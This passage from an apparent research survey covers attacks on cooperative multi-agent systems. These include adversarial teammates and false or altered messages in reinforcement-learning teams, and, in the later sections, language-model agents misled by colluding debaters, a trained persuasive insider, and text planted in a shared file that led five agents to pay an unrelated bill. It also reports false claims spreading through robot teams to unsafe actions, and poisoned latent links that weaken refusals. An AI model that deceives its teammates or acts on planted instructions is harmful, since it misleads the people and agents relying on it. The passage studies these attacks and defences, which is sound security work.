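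The predators in *SUB PLAY* also remained vulnerable after five rounds of retraining. Switching between several policies made almost no difference when the attacker could train against all of them. When the attacker had access to only a third of them, the attack was usually weaker, by up to 43%, but sometimes slightly stronger.

Another approach is to train the team from the start to expect that a member might be hostile. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out that research on agents that must work with strangers has almost always assumed the strangers want to help. They argue that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from an unskilled partner, and they suggest inferring which one it is dealing with from the other agent's actions.

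The defence by Li and colleagues does this by treating the team's task as a Bayesian game, in which players don't know each other's types. At the start of each training episode, each member gets a type θ, 0 for honest or 1 for hostile, and at most one member is hostile. An attacker chooses any hostile member's actions. The others don't know who is hostile, or whether anyone is.

Earlier methods can be described as choosing the team's policy π to achieve

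max over π of E[ min over α of V_θ ], with θ drawn from p(θ)

Here V_θ is the team's expected total reward when the types are θ, α is the attacker's policy, and p(θ) is the probability of each combination of types before the episode begins. The result is a compromise between trusting every teammate and trusting none. Some earlier methods treated every teammate as hostile, which can make a team too cautious to cooperate.

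The new method replaces p(θ) with p(θ | H), where H is everything the agent has seen and done so far. Suppose an agent starts out giving a teammate a 10% chance of being hostile. Hostile teammates leave a fight 60% of the time and honest ones 10% of the time. If this teammate leaves, the probability that it is hostile rises to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

If it leaves a second time, the probability rises to 80%. The agent can cooperate fully at first and become more careful as the evidence builds up. In practice, the agent can't calculate the probabilities exactly because it doesn't know its teammates' policies. A network therefore learns to estimate the probabilities during training, when the true types are known.

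Li and colleagues tested the method on a simple matrix game, a task where agents gather food together, and a battle of four soldiers against three. They froze each team and trained new attackers against every member in turn, a test that many earlier defences failed or skipped. With a hostile member, the defended teams did about as well as teams that were told who was hostile. The defended teams also earned higher rewards than the comparison methods, by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in the food task and 25.45% in the battle. These figures are averages over tests with hostile members, random members, altered observations and attackers trained against other teams.

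When everyone was honest, the defended teams did about as well as teams trained by MAPPO, a standard method with no such defence. This is much better than the 60-point loss from retraining, although the tasks differ. An honest team of four has a soldier to spare against three enemies, so suspicion might reduce performance more in a team that needs every member to do its job perfectly.

The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the experimental results suggest. Li and colleagues prove that the method does at least as well as the earlier approach as time goes to infinity, when the agents have become certain of everyone's type, but a battle may end long before that. An attacker could also behave honestly until a decisive moment, giving its teammates little evidence of its type. The attackers in these tests could have learned to do this because they trained against the finished teams, but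 each attacker worked alone.

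## How a false message misleads a trained team

A hostile soldier can mislead its teammates by walking the wrong way. If the team has a communication channel, the soldier can also send false signals while moving exactly as an honest one would. Teams that develop their own signals seem especially easy to mislead, because every message their members received in training came from an agent that shared their reward.

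### Two ways to learn a signal

The signals in a learned channel mean nothing when training starts. They gain meaning because the team scores higher when senders and receivers use them consistently. Two designs from 2016 show how this happens, one using continuous signals and one using discrete symbols.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced the continuous design, CommNet. Each agent j keeps a list of numbers, hⱼ, that summarises what it has observed. In every round of communication it receives the average of the other agents' lists and updates its own:

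cⱼ = Σ hₖ / (J − 1), summed over the other agents k

new hⱼ = f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

J is the number of agents, and f is a small neural network that they all share. After the last round, another layer turns each hⱼ into a choice of action. Because every step is ordinary arithmetic, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in one agent's signal would change another agent's action. It can then adjust the sender and the receiver together.

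Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treated sending a message as another action. In one method, RIAL, each agent's network estimates the reward that will follow from each possible movement and each possible symbol. The agent usually picks the movement and the symbol with the highest estimates, but sometimes picks at random to explore. Only symbols pass between the agents, so a sender learns whether a symbol was useful only from the reward that follows. A second method, DIAL, gives senders more direct feedback. During training, the messages are real numbers, and corrections flow back through the channel from the receiver's network to the sender's. After training, each number is converted to 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

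Agents can come to depend heavily on such signals. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on a simulated traffic junction with up to ten cars, each of which saw only the adjacent cells. A run failed if any two cars collided within 40 steps. The best version of CommNet failed in 1.6% of runs, compared with 9.4% for the same type of network without communication. Cars that could see nothing around them still avoided collisions 90% of the time. In a different version of the task, *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) measured a success rate of about 30% without messages, while earlier researchers had reported 93% with them.

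Foerster and colleagues point out that a sender earns a reward for a useful message only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the sender learns to stop sending it. Training therefore rewards the receiving cars for acting on messages and never for doubting them.

A small example from Garrido-Merchán shows how much this trust can lower a team's score. A sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, which are equally likely, and a receiver has to choose the matching action. Both score 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without a channel, the receiver guesses and they average 0.5. With a channel that carries two symbols, they can match every time and average 1. If someone then replaces the sender with one that swaps the symbols, a receiver that has stopped learning will be wrong every time and score 0, which is worse than having no channel.

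### What the word "clear" is worth

Consider the unmarked crossing again, and suppose a car that can't see it has to rely on reports from other cars. The crossing is occupied 30% of the time, and an honest report of "clear" or "busy" is right 99% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the crossing is occupied when the report is "clear":

0.3 × 0.01 / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.4%

Suppose a fifth of the senders now say "clear" whatever they see. When the crossing is occupied, the receiver hears "clear" with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.208. When it is free, the probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 = 0.992. The risk after hearing "clear" becomes

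0.3 × 0.208 / (0.3 × 0.208 + 0.7 × 0.992) = 8.2%

This is about 19 times the risk during the receiver's training. The change would be hard for the receiver to detect from the messages alone, since 76% of them are now "clear" instead of 70%.

With the scores used earlier (1 for crossing alone, −10 for a collision and 0 for waiting), going after a "clear" used to score 0.95 on average and now scores 0.09, which is still slightly better than waiting. Once more than about 22% of senders lie, the risk of a collision exceeds 1/11 and the car should wait, but a car with a frozen policy will keep going. If half the senders lie, that car scores an average of −0.97 per "clear" it receives.

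The 8.2% is an average over honest and lying senders. A "clear" from an honest car still leaves a risk of 0.4%, while a "clear" from a liar carries no information and leaves the risk at 30%. A receiver that could distinguish honest senders from liars would do much better than one given only the number of liars. Reports of "busy" are as reliable as before, because these liars never send them.

### Why a rational receiver would discount the message

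Economists call this kind of message cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes it as free to send, not binding on the sender, and impossible for the receiver to verify. Cheap talk causes no trouble when both sides want the same outcome, but a sender with different interests may gain by lying.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much information a sender can convey to a receiver when their interests partly conflict. In a simple version of the model, the sender knows how many minutes the crossing will stay busy, a number θ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver hears a message from the sender and chooses a waiting time y. The receiver's loss is (y − θ)², so it wants to wait exactly θ minutes. The sender's loss is (y − θ − b)², so it wants the receiver to wait b minutes longer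 than that.

If both sides are rational and understand each other's interests, the sender can't credibly report the exact time. It can only indicate which of several intervals θ lies in. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the boundaries between the intervals:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b, starting at 0 and ending at 1

With b = 0.1, there can be at most two intervals, divided at 0.3. The receiver waits 0.15 minutes after one message and 0.65 after the other. A sender at the boundary would like a wait of 0.4 minutes, which is equally far from both waits, so it has no reason to lie. If b is 0.25 or more, the messages convey no information. The same is true in a zero-sum game, where the receiver can do no better than ignore the messages.

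Experiments with learning agents fit this fairly well. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), cheap talk helped agents negotiate when each agent's reward included the other's, but not when each was rewarded only for its own outcome. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that a sender that learns by a standard algorithm and a sophisticated but short-sighted receiver can't learn any equilibrium when their preferences conflict.

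These results assume that the receiver takes the sender's interests into account, which a frozen receiver can't do. If the receiver has learned to wait exactly as long as the message says, the sender can report θ + b, up to the maximum of 1, and get the wait it wants. Whether this trust hurts the receiver depends on how far the newcomer's aims differ from the team's. With b = 0.1, the trusting receiver's average loss is about 0.01, compared with 0.03 in the rational equilibrium, where the messages are vaguer. With b = 0.5, its average loss is about 0.17, twice the 0.08 it would have if it ignored the messages.

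### A selfish newcomer

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent would learn to lie to a trained team without a reward for doing so. Their agents move around a grid and see only the area near them. Each one encodes what it sees as a list of numbers and sends this to the agents within range, which combine the messages and pass them on. There were three tasks:

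- In the coverage task, six agents explore a map full of obstacles. An agent earns 1 point whenever it enters a cell that nobody has visited.
- In the split coverage task, the six agents start in the left half of the map, and only new cells in the right half earn points.
- In the path planning task, 16 agents share a small warehouse. Each earns 1 point for every step it spends at its own goal, for up to 50 steps. Two agents can't occupy the same cell, and they have to communicate because none of them knows where the others are.

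Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a cooperative team in which every agent learned to raise everyone's rewards. They then froze the team, replaced one member with a newcomer, and trained the newcomer to maximise only its own reward. Learning to exploit the team took longer than learning to cooperate. In the coverage task, for example, the newcomer trained for 40 million steps, compared with 20 million for the team.

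The table gives the average reward per agent, with the team's figure before the newcomer's.

| Task | Original team | Newcomer can't send messages | Newcomer sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

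(The original team's coverage figures seem to be for five agents, since six agents averaging 67.1 would have visited more cells than the map has.)

Sending messages more than doubled the newcomer's reward, and in split coverage more than tripled it. The team is one member short in both middle columns, so losing an ally can't explain the difference between them. This is a better control than most of the attacks on teams had.

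In the coverage tasks, the messages moved reward from the team to the newcomer but hardly changed the total for all agents, which went from 339 to 332 in one task and stayed at 265 in the other. In path planning, the total fell from 438 to 171 although the newcomer gained only about 20 points, so a selfish agent that sends false messages can reduce the others' reward by far more than it gains.

#### What the newcomer sent

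Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an honest agent's observation from the message it sent, then used it to decode the whole group's messages. The honest agents' decoded messages matched what those agents had seen. The newcomer's messages decoded to false maps of where it had been or, in path planning, to a false goal.

The receivers, like the decoder, had learned only the honest code. So even if a false reading just meant that the newcomer had developed a private code, the receivers couldn't read that code either. Blumenkamp and Prorok decoded the receivers' estimates of the coverage of the whole map, and found that these were wrong too when the newcomer was sending messages.

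The newcomer learned to mislead the team only when it could gain from doing so. In one test, it had the left half of a map to itself while the team covered the right half, though they could still communicate. Its messages then did not affect anyone's reward, which is consistent with the theory of cheap talk. An agent can therefore send malicious communications without having any goal of harming the team.

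#### What retraining achieved

When the team resumed training with the newcomer, it recovered most of what it had lost, and the newcomer ended up with less than it had earned when it sent no messages. However, the newcomer does not seem to have kept learning during this stage, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left the training of both sides together for future work. The simulated runners that learned to beat one attacker lost just as often to the next, so another newcomer might well find a different way to mislead the retrained team.

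It is also unclear how realistic the attack is, because training the newcomer required access to its teammates' networks to calculate how its messages would change their probabilities of choosing each action. The survey by Standen and colleagues nevertheless lists the attack as black-box. An outsider would need either a copy of the team or a method that learns from rewards alone, which would probably take longer.

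*A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) proposes that receivers judge whether an agent is behaving cooperatively before they accept its messages. This could work against a newcomer that visibly grabs territory, but it would do little against an attacker that acts cooperatively and lies only in its messages.

### A compromised teammate

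*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) studies that kind of attacker. It takes over one member of a trained team but lets it keep moving as before. The attacker adds a change δ to the message m that the member would have sent, so the others receive m + δ.

A network chooses δ from the member's own observations, the messages it has received and the message it was about to send. It learns by PPO, the algorithm that trained the robot attackers, and tries to maximise

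−(team's total reward) − α · (size of the change)²

The second term keeps the false message close to the honest one, which makes it harder to detect. The attacker doesn't need to look inside its teammates' networks.

The attack worked against three communication methods. In a task where predators used CommNet to hunt prey together, an untrained attacker, whose changes were essentially random noise, did little harm. After training, it reduced the team's reward by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalised failed attempts to catch prey. In a traffic junction task where receivers learn which messages to focus on most, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% with one junction and from 94.9% to 88.8% with four connected junctions. The team's win rate also dropped sharply in two StarCraft II battles, including one where only one unit could locate the enemy and had to tell the others.

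#### Repairing the message

As a defence, Xue and colleagues placed a filter between the senders and the receivers:

1. A detector estimates how likely each message is to be malicious, and flags some of them.
2. A second network, the reconstructor, rewrites each flagged message to resemble what the sender would have said honestly.
3. The receivers get the rewritten messages along with the ones that the detector did not flag.

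During training, the researchers know which messages are false and what the honest versions were, so both networks can learn from the right answers. They also train the reconstructor on honest messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that a false alarm does less damage.

With the filter, the predators' reward rose back towards its original level, and success at the single junction rose to 96.4%. Success at the four junctions rose to 93.2%, but results there varied too much between runs to confirm an improvement. Both parts of the filter were necessary, since the team recovered poorly when the researchers replaced the reconstructed messages with random ones or picked at random which sender's message to rewrite.

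The filter may be able to reconstruct the honest message because the false message still contains it, changed by a limited amount. If a sender invents a message from nothing, as the liar who always says "clear" does, the filter may be able to discard it but can't recover what the sender saw.

#### Attacking the filter

Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it. The predators' reward fell by around 30% in one version of the task and 20% in the other, so most of the protection had depended on the attacker not adapting. The defences for the robots and Go programs had the same weakness.

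Their answer, which they call ℜ-MACRL, is to train many attackers and many filters. It treats the contest as a zero-sum game:

1. Play every attacker against every filter, and enter the team's average reward in a table.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of that table, which gives each side a set of probabilities for choosing among its policies.
3. Train a new attacker against this mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
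4. Add the new policies to the table and repeat.

A mixture of filters can protect a team better than either filter alone. Suppose filter A earns the team 40 against one attack and 28 against another, while filter B earns 30 and 38. A team that always uses A can be sure of only 28, and one that always uses B can be sure of only 30. A team that uses A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time averages 34 against either attack.

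The mixtures did modestly better than a single filter in all six tasks. The team's reward was 2% to 11% higher in the four tasks with positive rewards, and its penalties at the junctions were 4% to 5% lower. Xue and colleagues do not report training one more attacker against the finished mixture, which would have been the most demanding test. They also tried two independent attackers in teams of four. The attackers learned faster than a single one had, and the filter restored the team's performance, but more slowly.

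*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) also objects that such defences typically add stages of communication, so a team needs more resources to train and run. It proposes replacing the networks' continuous messages with symbolic ones that are more robust and easier to read.

### Messages altered on the way

An attacker who can't join the team or take over a member may still be able to change messages in transit. *Finding the Weakest Link*, by Standen and colleagues, studies an attacker that does this to one agent at a time. The attacker knows the agent's network and can change each message by a distance of up to 1. It must choose which agent to attack, which messages to change and when.

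The experiments covered teams whose agents shared their full observations and teams whose agents used RIAL with four possible symbols. The table gives the results for the largest task, where up to 20 cars had to get through four junctions.

| Type of message | Collisions without an attack | Most collisions under any attack | Highest share of attacked steps in which the car's action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
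| Shared observations | 0.14 | 22.0 | 100% |
| RIAL symbols | 0.16 | 0.67 | 21% |

Changing a car's action was not enough to cause a crash. One attack on the cars that shared observations changed the victim's action every time, yet collisions rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. The attack apparently came when stopping and going were about equally good. The attack that caused 22 collisions used an existing timing rule, which is to attack when the victim's estimated value for its best action is much higher than for its worst.

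The attacker usually aims to make the victim change its planned action to any other. Standen and colleagues also tried pushing the victim towards the action it rated worst, and weighting each action by how much worse it seemed than the best one. With their own timing method, these two aims reduced the 20-car team's reward from −28 to between −152 and −228, while the usual aim reduced it only to about −31.

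This difference is surprising, because a car can only stop or go, so all three aims push it towards the same alternative. Timing probably explains it again. Their method attacks when the victim's network is most sensitive to a change in its messages, as measured by the gradient of the chosen aim. For the usual aim, the gradient tends to be large when the car is nearly undecided, and a wrong choice then does little harm, whereas for the other two it tends to be large when the car is confident.

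#### Why the discrete symbols held up

Each RIAL symbol in these experiments is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so any two symbols are at least 2 apart. An attacker who can change a message by at most 1 can move it at most halfway to the nearest other symbol. A receiver could undo practically all such changes by rounding each message to the nearest valid symbol. Standen and colleagues suggest this defence but did not test it, and they note that an attacker could still replace one symbol with another.

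It is also possible that the RIAL cars made little use of their messages. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested discrete symbols on a task with four junctions, the cars failed in 28.2% of runs, slightly more than the 26.9% for cars with no communication. They trained their symbols differently, so this result isn't conclusive for RIAL. But a team that had learned nothing useful from its messages would also look robust, and comparing the RIAL cars with cars that couldn't communicate would have helped to rule this out.

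Some attacks made the team perform better. In a simple navigation task, the reward rose from 1.56 to as much as 2.04 for agents that shared observations, and from 0.68 to as much as 1.38 for RIAL agents. Standen and colleagues had assumed that the agents were well trained, in which case forcing them to change their actions should never help. They conclude that the agents had probably learned good but suboptimal strategies, and that the attack sometimes pushed them into better behavior.

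Discrete messages offer much less protection when the attacker can substitute one valid message for another. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (2023), Wu, Ye and colleagues attacked teams that communicate in 16-bit strings by flipping some of the bits in transit. Their attacker learned from recordings of what the robots observed, sent and did, without access to the robots' networks or rewards. The attack reduced the team's reward in all three tasks. In a chase where the predators could also see for themselves, the learned flips misled the predators, while flipping the same number of bits at random had almost no effect. The attack also worked on small physical robots.

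#### Liars and interceptors

The boundary between a malicious message and an altered one isn't always clear. Standen and colleagues group the attack by Xue and colleagues with those that alter messages, because it changes an existing message. But the attacker controls the sender, which is entitled to use the channel, so for the receivers it is a malicious communication. The distinction matters for defence because a digital signature would expose someone who changes a message in transit, but not a compromised teammate that signs the false messages it sends.

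An interceptor can also damage the reputation of an honest agent, whereas an agent that lies under its own name damages only its own credibility. If receivers learn to distrust senders whose reports turn out to be false, changing one car's messages could lead the others to ignore that car even when its messages arrive intact.

*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) compares two attacks on a team of six agents in a StarCraft II battle where 90% of ordinary messages never arrived. In the first, false messages appeared on the links between any pair of agents. In the second, the attacker hijacked one to six agents and falsified most of their messages. A verifier that screens incoming messages restored the team's performance, even though the only false messages in its training were on the links.

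This is encouraging for defenders who can't tell in advance where an attack will come from. But the hijacked agents used the same three kinds of manipulation as the attacker on the links, and the researchers trained a separate verifier for each kind. Unlike Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer, none of the hijacked agents had learned for itself which lies would work.

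## Malicious messages between language-model agents

A large language model is a network trained to continue text. A language-model agent is such a model inside a program that passes it messages and carries out the actions it writes. These agents exchange ordinary text, so an attacker can start with a plausible sentence. The newcomer that Blumenkamp and Prorok trained, by contrast, needed tens of millions of steps to learn to exploit its team, because the team had invented its own communication code.

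### A claim or an instruction

A text message can contain a claim, such as "the north aisle is clear," or an instruction, such as "take the north aisle." The two are easy to confuse. For example, "the supervisor has cleared the north aisle" is a claim, but a receiver could treat it as permission to go.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, write what agent i does in each round as

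(mᵢ, yᵢ) ~ πᵢ( · | hᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the message the agent sends and yᵢ is its current decision. The context hᵢ contains the task, the agent's standing instructions, and all the earlier messages and decisions it can see. The model πᵢ receives this context as a single sequence of text. Developers label the source of each part and train models to give some sources priority. But this priority is a learned tendency, and no firm boundary separates instructions the model should follow from text it should only evaluate.

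The model's weights usually stay fixed throughout the conversation. Many of the experiments with robots and games froze the victim as a simplifying assumption, but language-model agents normally run this way. The attacker misleads an agent by changing h, without changing π. When the conversation ends, the false claim disappears with the context, unless an agent has saved it to a memory that it will read again. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, lists poisoned memories, injected messages and impersonation among the new threats to such agents.

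### One debate, round by round

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on debates among five agents, with an orchestrator that reads the final answers and decides the group's answer. All six run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker rewrites the standing instructions of three agents so that they all argue for the same wrong answer. The other two agents and the orchestrator are honest.

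The correct answer to one of the questions was *Avatar*, and the debate went like this:

1. Both honest agents answered *Avatar*. The three compromised agents answered *Endgame*.
2. Each agent read the other four responses. One honest agent changed its answer to "inconclusive" and the other to "ambiguous", while the compromised agents repeated *Endgame*.
3. The orchestrator read all five responses and returned *Endgame*.

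The two honest agents stopped defending the correct answer, *Avatar*, but did not adopt the false one, so *Endgame* received three votes and no other answer received any. When the three compromised agents each chose a wrong answer separately, both honest agents and the orchestrator stuck to *Avatar*.

Across 100 factual questions, the colluding agents overturned 28.3% of the answers that the group got right without an attack. Three compromised agents without a shared target overturned 11.3%. In every version of the attack, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the correct answer switched to a wrong one. Most of the damage therefore seems to have happened when the orchestrator weighed the responses, although it's unclear whether changing an answer to "inconclusive" counts as a switch.

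The orchestrator can also correct the group's mistake. In another debate, three agents gave a wrong name after reading forged documents, but the orchestrator compared the evidence and sided with the two agents that had not read them.

Newer models did much better against the three colluding agents:

| Model running all the agents | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% |
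| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3% |

These percentages match 15 questions out of 53, 4 out of 58 and 2 out of 61, so the difference between the two newer models could be due to chance. The compromised agents also ran on the newer models, so part of the improvement might come from those agents arguing less readily for a false answer rather than from the other agents resisting it better.

Small models give up correct answers more readily, even without an attacker. *SLMJury* (2026) describes debates among three copies of Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. When the copies initially disagreed, wrong arguments from the others swayed the correct one in 35% to 40% of cases. Any measurement of an attack on such agents needs this baseline, because the agents would have given up some correct answers anyway.

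The order of speaking matters too. In three-agent debates in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one honest agent had received false information. Depending on the test, another agent adopted its answer in 0% to 17% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke first, and in 24% to 62% when it spoke last. An experiment that always lets the attacker speak last will therefore make it look more persuasive than it is. (The agents in Liu and colleagues' debates all respond at the same time.)

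### An insider trained to persuade

Ju and colleagues trained an insider to change other agents' answers, whereas the compromised agents in *MADBench* were ordinary models with hostile instructions. The insider joined three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, for three rounds of debate on multiple-choice questions. It had access to the honest agents' standing instructions and records of about 3,000 earlier debates, but not to the agents' weights. It also took part in about 3,000 live debates during training.

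The honest agents' final accuracy was 68.9% without an attack and 25.4% with the insider. Under five attacks from earlier research, it was between 42.8% and 60.1%. These figures include only the honest agents' answers, so the insider could lower them only by persuasion. The insider reduced the number of correct answers from honest agents by 63%, but that drop doesn't measure how many of them abandoned a correct initial answer.

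The attackers were very different from those in *MADBench*, which may explain why this result is so far from the 3.26% reported there. When Ju and colleagues gave an untrained model the same goal, accuracy fell only to 61.0%. Most of the effect therefore came from training, which the attackers in *MADBench* did not have. The victims differed as well. One of the three honest agents had instructions that made it suggestible, and all three were much smaller than the strongest current models. The trained insider also lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points on four sets of questions it had not seen before, but against the same 9-billion-parameter model. Whether an insider trained this way could persuade a model like GPT-6 Astra is an open question.

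The insider ran on a 4-billion-parameter model, less than half the size of its victims. Like the Go program that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, it did not have to be more capable than its victims.

A second experiment compared an insider trained to disrupt a group with one that moved at random, a comparison missing from many studies of attacks on simulated teams. Three honest agents and the insider started at random positions on a line, and the honest agents had ten rounds to gather at one point. They succeeded in 45.8% of games without an attack, 30.4% when the insider chose its positions at random, and 14.0% when it was trained to disrupt them. Roughly half the harm therefore came from having a useless member in the group, and the rest from what the insider had learned.

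Without further training, the same insider also disrupted groups running on six other models. The damage varied widely, and larger models were not always more resistant. The success rate fell from 95.5% to 20.7% with Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 94.1% to 75.3% with Gemma-3-12B, a drop no larger than simpler attacks caused.

### How an instruction gains authority

An agent that would refuse an instruction from a stranger may follow the same instruction when it comes from a teammate. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, compare this to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a program with special permissions is tricked into using them for someone who has none. Among agents it can happen in three stages:

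1. Text from outside enters one agent's context, for example in a file or a request.
2. The agent repeats its content in its own words, as a report or a recommendation to the group.
3. The other agents receive a normal message from a colleague, with no sign of where the content came from.

As with a compromised teammate, a digital signature would not help. In a larger group, each receiver can also pass the message on.

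Liu and colleagues give an example with five GPT-4o agents whose user had asked only for a change of address. The attacker could not control any of the agents, but had added text to a shared file directing them to an unrelated bill that requested payment. A single agent given the same files read the bill, changed the address and paid nothing.

The five agents disagreed at first. Two recommended paying, one thought the bill might matter, one called it unrelated, and one mentioned only the address. After one round of debate, all five recommended paying, and the orchestrator sent the money. Every agent could read the instruction in the files from the start. The debate showed the other three that two agents endorsed it, and it turned an instruction from an untrusted file into a claim about what the user's task required.

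This is a single case, but debates also did worse than a single agent across the office tasks in *MADBench*. Unauthorised reading or writing was 1.2 to 3 times as common, depending on the attacker's goal. Persuasion may not explain all of this, because a debate counts as a failure if even one of its five agents obeys the planted text. If each agent independently had a 20% chance of obeying it, at least one of the five would do so 67% of the time, making failures more than three times as common as with a single agent, even without any persuasion.

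### False reports in robot teams

Most research on the security of language-model agents concerns what they read. In the review by Hossain and colleagues, 66% of the papers were mainly about problems such as injected instructions, and only 4.7% were about misused tools and other harmful actions. Huang and colleagues measured both how far a false claim travelled and how often it led to an unsafe action. They used simulated teams of three to nine robots, each with a language model as its planner, and five tasks:

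- Six four-legged robots patrol a warehouse, and each must stay in its own zone.
- Three robots work in a hospital, where they must not film in private areas.
- Five robots escort hazardous cargo and must keep their formation.
- Six ground robots and three drones patrol a warehouse together.
- Eight robots match items with carriers and must inspect both before handing anything over.

In the first three tasks, the robots message one another directly. The other two tasks use two different structures. In one, a central planner proposes a plan, which the robots then discuss among themselves. In the other, the robots report to a central planner, which gives each robot its assignment.

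The attacker is either an outsider or an insider. An outsider can only talk to one robot in ordinary language, and must get it to pass on an unsupported claim, for example about the state of a zone. An insider controls one robot and sends messages through its normal channel. Neither can change the models, tamper with other robots' messages or take over the central planner.

Each task has a list of possible unsafe actions, such as a particular robot leaving its zone. The table gives the average share of these actions that occurred when the robots' prompts included safety rules. It covers GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B.

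| Structure | Tasks | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots message one another | First three | 62% | 83% |
| Central plan, then discussion | Last two | 56% | 38% |
| Robots report to a central planner | Last two | 16% | 26% |

Reporting to a central planner was clearly safer than discussing a central plan. The robots had the same tasks in both structures, so the tasks can't explain the difference. The first row is harder to compare with the others. Direct messaging may be riskier, or the first three tasks may be easier to disrupt.

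When the robots discussed a central plan, an outsider caused 88% of the unsafe actions in the joint patrol, but only 23% in the matching task, where robots have to inspect items themselves. A false report seems to do less harm when the receiver needs its own evidence before it can act.

False claims also spread more widely than unsafe actions. When the claim came from an outsider, an average of 86% of the robots accepted it or passed it on, while 47% of the unsafe actions occurred. In one extreme case, an insider on the joint patrol got nearly half of the other robots, all running on GPT-4o, to take up its claims without causing any unsafe actions. Counting the agents that repeat a false claim can therefore greatly overstate the harm, at least in the short run.

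Outsiders sometimes did more damage than insiders, even though an insider could send any message that the outsider's robot would have sent. The insiders in these tests probably didn't make full use of their position, so their results may understate the danger.

Other features of the experiment could make the danger look greater than it is. The attacker could keep trying, and an outsider's attack averaged 69 messages in the warehouse patrol with GPT-4o. The main comparison is between prompts with and without safety rules, rather than teams with and without an attacker, so some unsafe actions might have been ordinary mistakes. Without the safety rules, the average share of unsafe actions rose from 47% to 62% in attacks by outsiders and from 54% to 79% in attacks by insiders. The paper's abstract also highlights some of the worst cases. Its figure of 88.3% for teams that report to a central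 planner comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo on one task with the safety rules removed.

The models are old, and the results depended heavily on which one the robots used. With the safety rules in place, an insider caused 78% of the unsafe actions on average when the robots ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 55% with Qwen3-235B and 29% with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues chose the first two partly because they resemble models used in commercial robots, so the results may be realistic for robots already in use, but they are a poor guide to teams running on the best models of 2026.

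### Internal vectors instead of text

Writing and reading text takes time, so some developers let agents exchange their internal vectors directly. These are the lists of numbers that a model computes while processing its input. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied systems that connect agents with a small trained network called a link:

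z = f(h), then y ~ p( · | q, z)

The link f converts the sender's internal vectors h into an input z for the receiver, which then answers the user's query q with a response y. Training changes only f and leaves both language models frozen. The link is a learned channel, like the continuous signals in CommNet, but it connects two pretrained language models.

The researchers tested three arrangements of small models (1 to 8 billion parameters). They trained the links on 1,904 harmless mathematics examples, then sent the systems harmful requests from four standard tests. The baseline was the same models communicating by text. Scores for harmful compliance run from 0, when the system never helps with such requests, to 100.

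| Arrangement | Text | Links trained on harmless data | Links trained on 10% poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 |
| Three agents in a row | 3.2 | 31.7 | 55.9 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 | 69.6 |
| Average | 6.7 | 27.9 | 58.2 |

The rise from 6.7 to 27.9 happened without an attacker. The links were trained without harmful examples and the models had not changed, but the combined system was about four times as compliant with harmful requests.

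The receivers do not seem to have lost the ability to refuse. In the two-agent system, the receiver's probability of beginning its reply with a refusal was 0.84 with text and 0.29 with the trained link. When the researchers forced the first word to be "Sorry", the compliance score fell from 31.1 to 1.6. Untrained links did not reduce refusals, since the receiver began with one 94% of the time. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the links for getting the receiver to complete tasks and did not reward them for preserving refusals.

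The training method also mattered. The links in the table learned by imitating correct answers. New links trained by reinforcement learning on harmless mathematics gave scores of only 7.9, 19.6 and 5.7. The last score is below the text baseline of 12.5, so vectors are not inherently less safe than text. The systems also did slightly better at mathematics, so a safer training method need not make them less useful.

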